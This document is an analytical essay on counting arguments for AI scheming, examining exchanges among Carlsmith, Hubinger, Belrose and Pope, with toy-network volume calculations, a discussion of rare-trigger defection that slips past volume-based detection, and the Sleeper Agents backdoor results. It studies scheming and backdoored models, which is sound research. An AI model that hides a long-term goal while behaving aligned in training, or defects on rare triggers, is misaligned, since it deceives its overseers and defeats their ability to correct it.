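In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith compares training to a man called Bob who eats out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's taste should think he probably chose a Chinese restaurant. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that estimate much. In the same way, the fact that training doesn't overfit is only weak evidence about a network's goals, unless networks that generalize share some property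 that schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which leads back to the simplicity argument.

The analogy supports the modest point that a method can fail in one case without the opposite conclusion being true in another. But restaurants are natural units to count because Bob picks one of them, whereas it is unclear what the units are for networks.

### Hubinger's count in bits

Hubinger replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had not set up the count properly. (He is identifiable because others in the thread call him Evan and he refers to "our Sleeper Agents results".) He treats programs as infinite strings of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a program needs only its first n bits, the rest can be anything, so the probability of drawing it is 2⁻ⁿ.

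Suppose one program captures the pattern in the data with n bits and another memorizes the data with 2n bits. The memorizing program needs another m bits to specify what it does on new inputs, so there are 2^m versions of it. Each version has probability 2^−(2n+m), and together they have probability 2^−2n. The program that captures the pattern has probability 2^−n, so it is 2ⁿ times as probable as all 2^m memorizing programs combined. Hubinger's count therefore predicts that networks generalize.

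He applies the same count to goals. Suppose the simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. A schemer's objective takes *l* bits to make it long-term and *b* more bits to specify which long-term objective it is. Any setting of those *b* bits gives a schemer, so schemers as a class have probability 2⁻ˡ, against 2⁻ᵃ for the aligned objective. Schemers are therefore more probable whenever *l* is smaller than *a*.

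With a = 30, l = 20 and b = 15, each scheming objective takes 35 bits and is 32 times less likely than the aligned one, which takes 30. But there are 32,768 scheming objectives, so together they are 1,024 times as likely as the aligned one. Comparing only the simplest member of each class, as in the simplicity argument, therefore favors the aligned objective, while adding up the probabilities of all members favors schemers.

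Hubinger accepts that one could dispute whether l is smaller than a. He also agrees with a commenter that the calculation assumes only one non-scheming objective gets high reward. If there were 1,024 such objectives of 30 bits each, the two classes would be equally likely.

One of the post's two writers replied that no probability measure gives every infinite string the same probability, and that there is no reason to expect arguments about Turing machines to apply to neural networks. The first objection fails, since flipping a fair coin for each bit defines such a measure, which gives every single string probability zero. The second is more serious, and Hubinger himself calls the coin-flip picture only a reasonable first approximation and says that simplicity is not the only thing training favors.

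### Counting functions and counting weights

Another commenter suggested that both counting arguments go wrong because they count functions, although many weight settings can compute the same function. Hubinger replied that he would be much happier with this diagnosis. He wrote that the counting arguments he likes had always concerned parameterizations, and that counting directly in function space doesn't work. A commenter on Alex Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* likewise wrote that Hubinger and others associated with counting arguments don't endorse counting functions.

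The commenter was not convinced, because Hubinger had said in a talk that there is essentially only one model of the fully aligned kind. That can't be a count of weight settings, since rescaling alone gives a network infinitely many of them. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation. He wrote that with infinite bit strings there would be countably many, though he usually prefers priors that limit computation and leave only finitely many.

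In this comment, which appears under her name in the AI Optimists cross-post, Belrose objects to indifference in general, not only to indifference over functions. She writes that the correct version of the argument uses the whole volume under the initialization prior, the distribution that initializes the weights, instead of ordinary volume. She wouldn't call that a counting argument, but concedes that this may be a matter of terminology. She and Hubinger therefore agree that giving every function an equal share is the wrong measure, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how another measure ranks schemers.

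The choice can reverse a ranking. Take the network with two hidden units,

f(x) = a₁ · max(w₁x, 0) + a₂ · max(w₂x, 0),

and train it only on x = 1, y = 1. The network must return x for positive inputs, but for negative inputs it can return c|x| with any c. Now compare the networks that return 0 for negative inputs, to within a tolerance of 0.01 in c, with those that return something positive. The shares below refer to the weights that fit the training example to within 0.01.

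| Way of counting | Returns 0 for negative x | Returns a positive number for negative x |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, in steps of 0.02 for c up to 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Weights, Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 | 43% | 29% |
| Weights, Gaussian prior with standard deviation 2 | 29% | 35% |

Counting functions favors a positive output by 100 to 1, and by more if c may exceed 2. Under the narrower prior, the single function that returns 0 has more volume than all the functions with positive output combined, because the output for negative inputs is exactly 0 whenever both units respond to positive inputs. Under the wider prior, it has less. If one column stood for an aligned goal and the other for a scheming one, the claim "there are more schemers" would be true in some rows and false in others.

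### What the claim has to specify

Anyone who claims that training favors goal g over goal h first needs to define "has goal g" as a set of networks. Belrose and Pope think that goals are only a way of categorizing patterns of behavior, and argue that a system's goal can't change unless its behavior changes in some possible situation. On this view, for each function, the set contains either all the weight settings that compute it or none of them, so a measure on functions is enough. Carlsmith replies that people do have explicitly represented goals, as when someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, and that a model could be goal-directed in the same way.

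If a goal is a particular internal representation, the set of weight settings that have the goal might include some that compute a given function and leave out others that compute the same function. A measure that gives equal functions equal values couldn't distinguish them, so passing the strictest of the three tests would be a drawback. A prior on weights would still assign the set a probability, but we would need a way to tell from a network's internals whether it belongs to the set.

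The claim also needs a rule for comparing sets. Flatness and norm assign a number to each network, so the rule could compare the best member of each set, the average, or something else. Weight decay is a reason to compare the members with the smallest norm. Volume adds up over the members, so it can favor a set of many unlikely networks over a set with one fairly likely network.

The starting point matters too. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of scheming concerns goal-directed models that developers train on varied, long tasks, and such training usually starts from a model that already knows a great deal. If W is the set of networks with that knowledge and G the set with the goal, the relevant volume is

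P(G and W) / P(W),

under a prior that describes the network before the later training starts. The Gaussian distribution of the original starting weights is a poor substitute, because pretraining doesn't leave the network at a random member of W.

The table applies the three tests to the measures and lists what remains to be stated. Its last column gives the known link to training.

| Measure | Unchanged by new coordinates | Unchanged by symmetries | Equal for equal functions | What one must state | Link to training |
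|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flatness | no | not by rescaling | no | coordinates, loss, data | step size limits the largest curvature |
| Corrected flatness | yes, if the metric is converted | yes, for symmetries that the metric respects | not in general | metric, loss, data | same limit, if the optimizer uses that metric |
| Squared norm | no | not by rescaling | no | coordinates | weight decay lowers it |
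| Smallest norm | only if the norm is converted | yes | yes | norm, architecture | weight decay, but not below normalization layers |
| Whole volume | yes, if the prior is converted | yes | yes | prior, tolerance, inputs | disputed |
| Local volume | yes, for linear changes with a converted prior | not by rescaling | no | prior, tolerance, inputs, weight setting | indirect evidence only |
| Learning coefficient | yes, for smooth invertible changes | yes | only its smallest value over all settings | loss, data | proofs for Bayesian learners only |

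A claim about goals is hardest to defend in the last column. Scherlis and Belrose propose a version of the volume hypothesis that would supply what is missing there for whole volume. They find it reasonable that training reaches low-loss regions in proportion to their prior volume, even if it doesn't behave like a Bayesian learner within each region. They also suggest that optimizers such as Adam partly undo the advantage of functions with large volume. If they are right, the prior is a less reliable guide for language models, which developers mostly train with Adam or a variant of it.

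### Aligned and scheming networks that behave alike in training

The hard case is an aligned network and a scheming one that give the same output on every training input. They have the same loss at every step, so the training data alone can't favor either. For a Bayesian learner, the odds are

P(schemer | data) / P(aligned | data) = P(schemer and fits the data) / P(aligned and fits the data).

Both probabilities on the right are volumes that depend on how much of weight space produces each kind of behavior outside training. Computing them requires comparing behavior on inputs not used in training.

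The network with two hidden units can serve as a toy model of this. Let max(x, 0) be the aligned network and |x| the schemer, and suppose training uses only positive inputs. The table gives each function's volume under a standard Gaussian prior with a tolerance of 0.01, and its smallest learning coefficient, with the squared difference from the function's own outputs as the loss.

| Quantity | Inputs compared | max(x, 0) | \|x\| |
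|---|---|---|---|
| Whole volume | positive only | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole volume | positive and negative | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Smallest learning coefficient | positive only | ½ | ½ |
| Smallest learning coefficient | positive and negative | ½ | 1 |

On positive inputs the two functions are the same, so they have the same volume and learning coefficient. When negative inputs are included, |x| again has far less volume, and its learning coefficient is twice as large. But schemers as a group, meaning all the functions that return something other than 0 for negative inputs, have 57% of the volume that fits the training data, against 43% for max(x, 0). So Hubinger's point about adding up many unlikely members holds for weights as well as bits, although the advantage here is small.

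Local volume differs because it depends on the weights and not only on the outputs. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two kinds of region around a network. One contains weight settings with low loss on labeled data, and the other contains settings whose predictions stay close to the network's own. The low-loss region of an aligned network can extend to schemers. In the toy network with w₂ = −1, for example, raising a₂ from 0 to 1 turns max(x, 0) into |x| without changing the output for any positive input. The region of similar predictions has the same problem if one compares predictions only on training inputs. But comparing predictions requires no labels, so one can add any other inputs.

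A scheming network might also have an unusual local volume on the training inputs. During training, it would reason about whether to defect, so those inputs could constrain its weights more than those of a network that simply does the task. But networks that compute the same function can differ in local volume, as with the two ways of returning zero for every input. A difference between two models that behave alike therefore shows only that their weights are arranged differently. One would need known examples of scheming and non-scheming networks to learn which values go with scheming.

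Rare triggers make this harder. Suppose the schemer acts differently on one input in a million, and its predictions there differ from the aligned network's by 100 nats of KL divergence, a huge difference. Averaged over all inputs, this comes to 0.0001 nats, a hundredth of the tolerance that Scherlis and Belrose used for Pythia, so by that standard the schemer behaves like the aligned network. One could tighten the tolerance or give the triggers more weight, but weighting the triggers requires knowing them, and someone who knows them could also run the model on them and watch what it does. Volume would still help predict how often training produces such a model, but would add little to detecting one.

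The tests by Scherlis and Belrose on a poisoned image classifier and by EleutherAI on deliberately misaligned language models come close to this case. Their final results pointed in opposite directions, and neither test included an estimate of the volume of all networks with a given goal.

Hubinger pointed to a different kind of evidence in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, his group trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appears, then applied safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but not in large ones. A commenter objected that the researchers had put the behavior there on purpose, so the result doesn't show how it would arise on its own. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was too strong a word, but still considers the results strong evidence that training wouldn't remove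 deception. The experiments measure whether a behavior persists once it exists, not how much weight space it occupies, and a behavior could persist because safety training rarely uses inputs on which it would be penalized.

### What rough simplicity is still worth

One might object that these requirements are too strict, since people often reason well with rough notions of simplicity, and a rough argument can still shift beliefs. Matthew Barnett makes a similar point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He calls the strict counting argument very weak and the hazy one weak, but doesn't accept that the hazy one is "literally" no evidence. Belrose replied that it is fair to say "no evidence" when the amount is negligible.

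We could rely more on rough judgments of simplicity if different measures usually agreed. Carlsmith has the impression that measures of complexity often give similar results, although he doesn't want to assume that there is one objective simplicity behind them. In the small networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues, for example, volume, compressibility and formula length tended to agree. But nobody in this exchange compares several measures for goals, and in the toy networks the ranking of two functions changed with the depth, the tolerance or the prior. A claim that a goal is simple is more credible if it holds under several measures that nobody could have chosen to suit the conclusion.

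Knowing which kind of network simplicity favors matters more than knowing exactly how strongly. Suppose someone thinks that scheming and non-scheming networks are equally likely before considering simplicity, and gives a 50% chance that simplicity makes schemers ten times as likely and a 50% chance that it has no effect. The probability of a schemer rises to about 70%. If the second possibility is instead that simplicity makes schemers ten times less likely, the probability stays at 50%, however strongly training favors simple networks.

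Carlsmith's view is closer to the second case than his simplicity argument suggests. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he writes that the extra thinking scheming requires seems to matter more than the simpler goals it allows. He also regards counting arguments as a way to reason when one knows little about what training favors, and says direct evidence could quickly outweigh them.

Barnett finds another argument for scheming more plausible, which is that developers may accidentally reward scheming systems more than honest ones. This argument needs no measure of simplicity or volume, because the two kinds of system would get different rewards in training.
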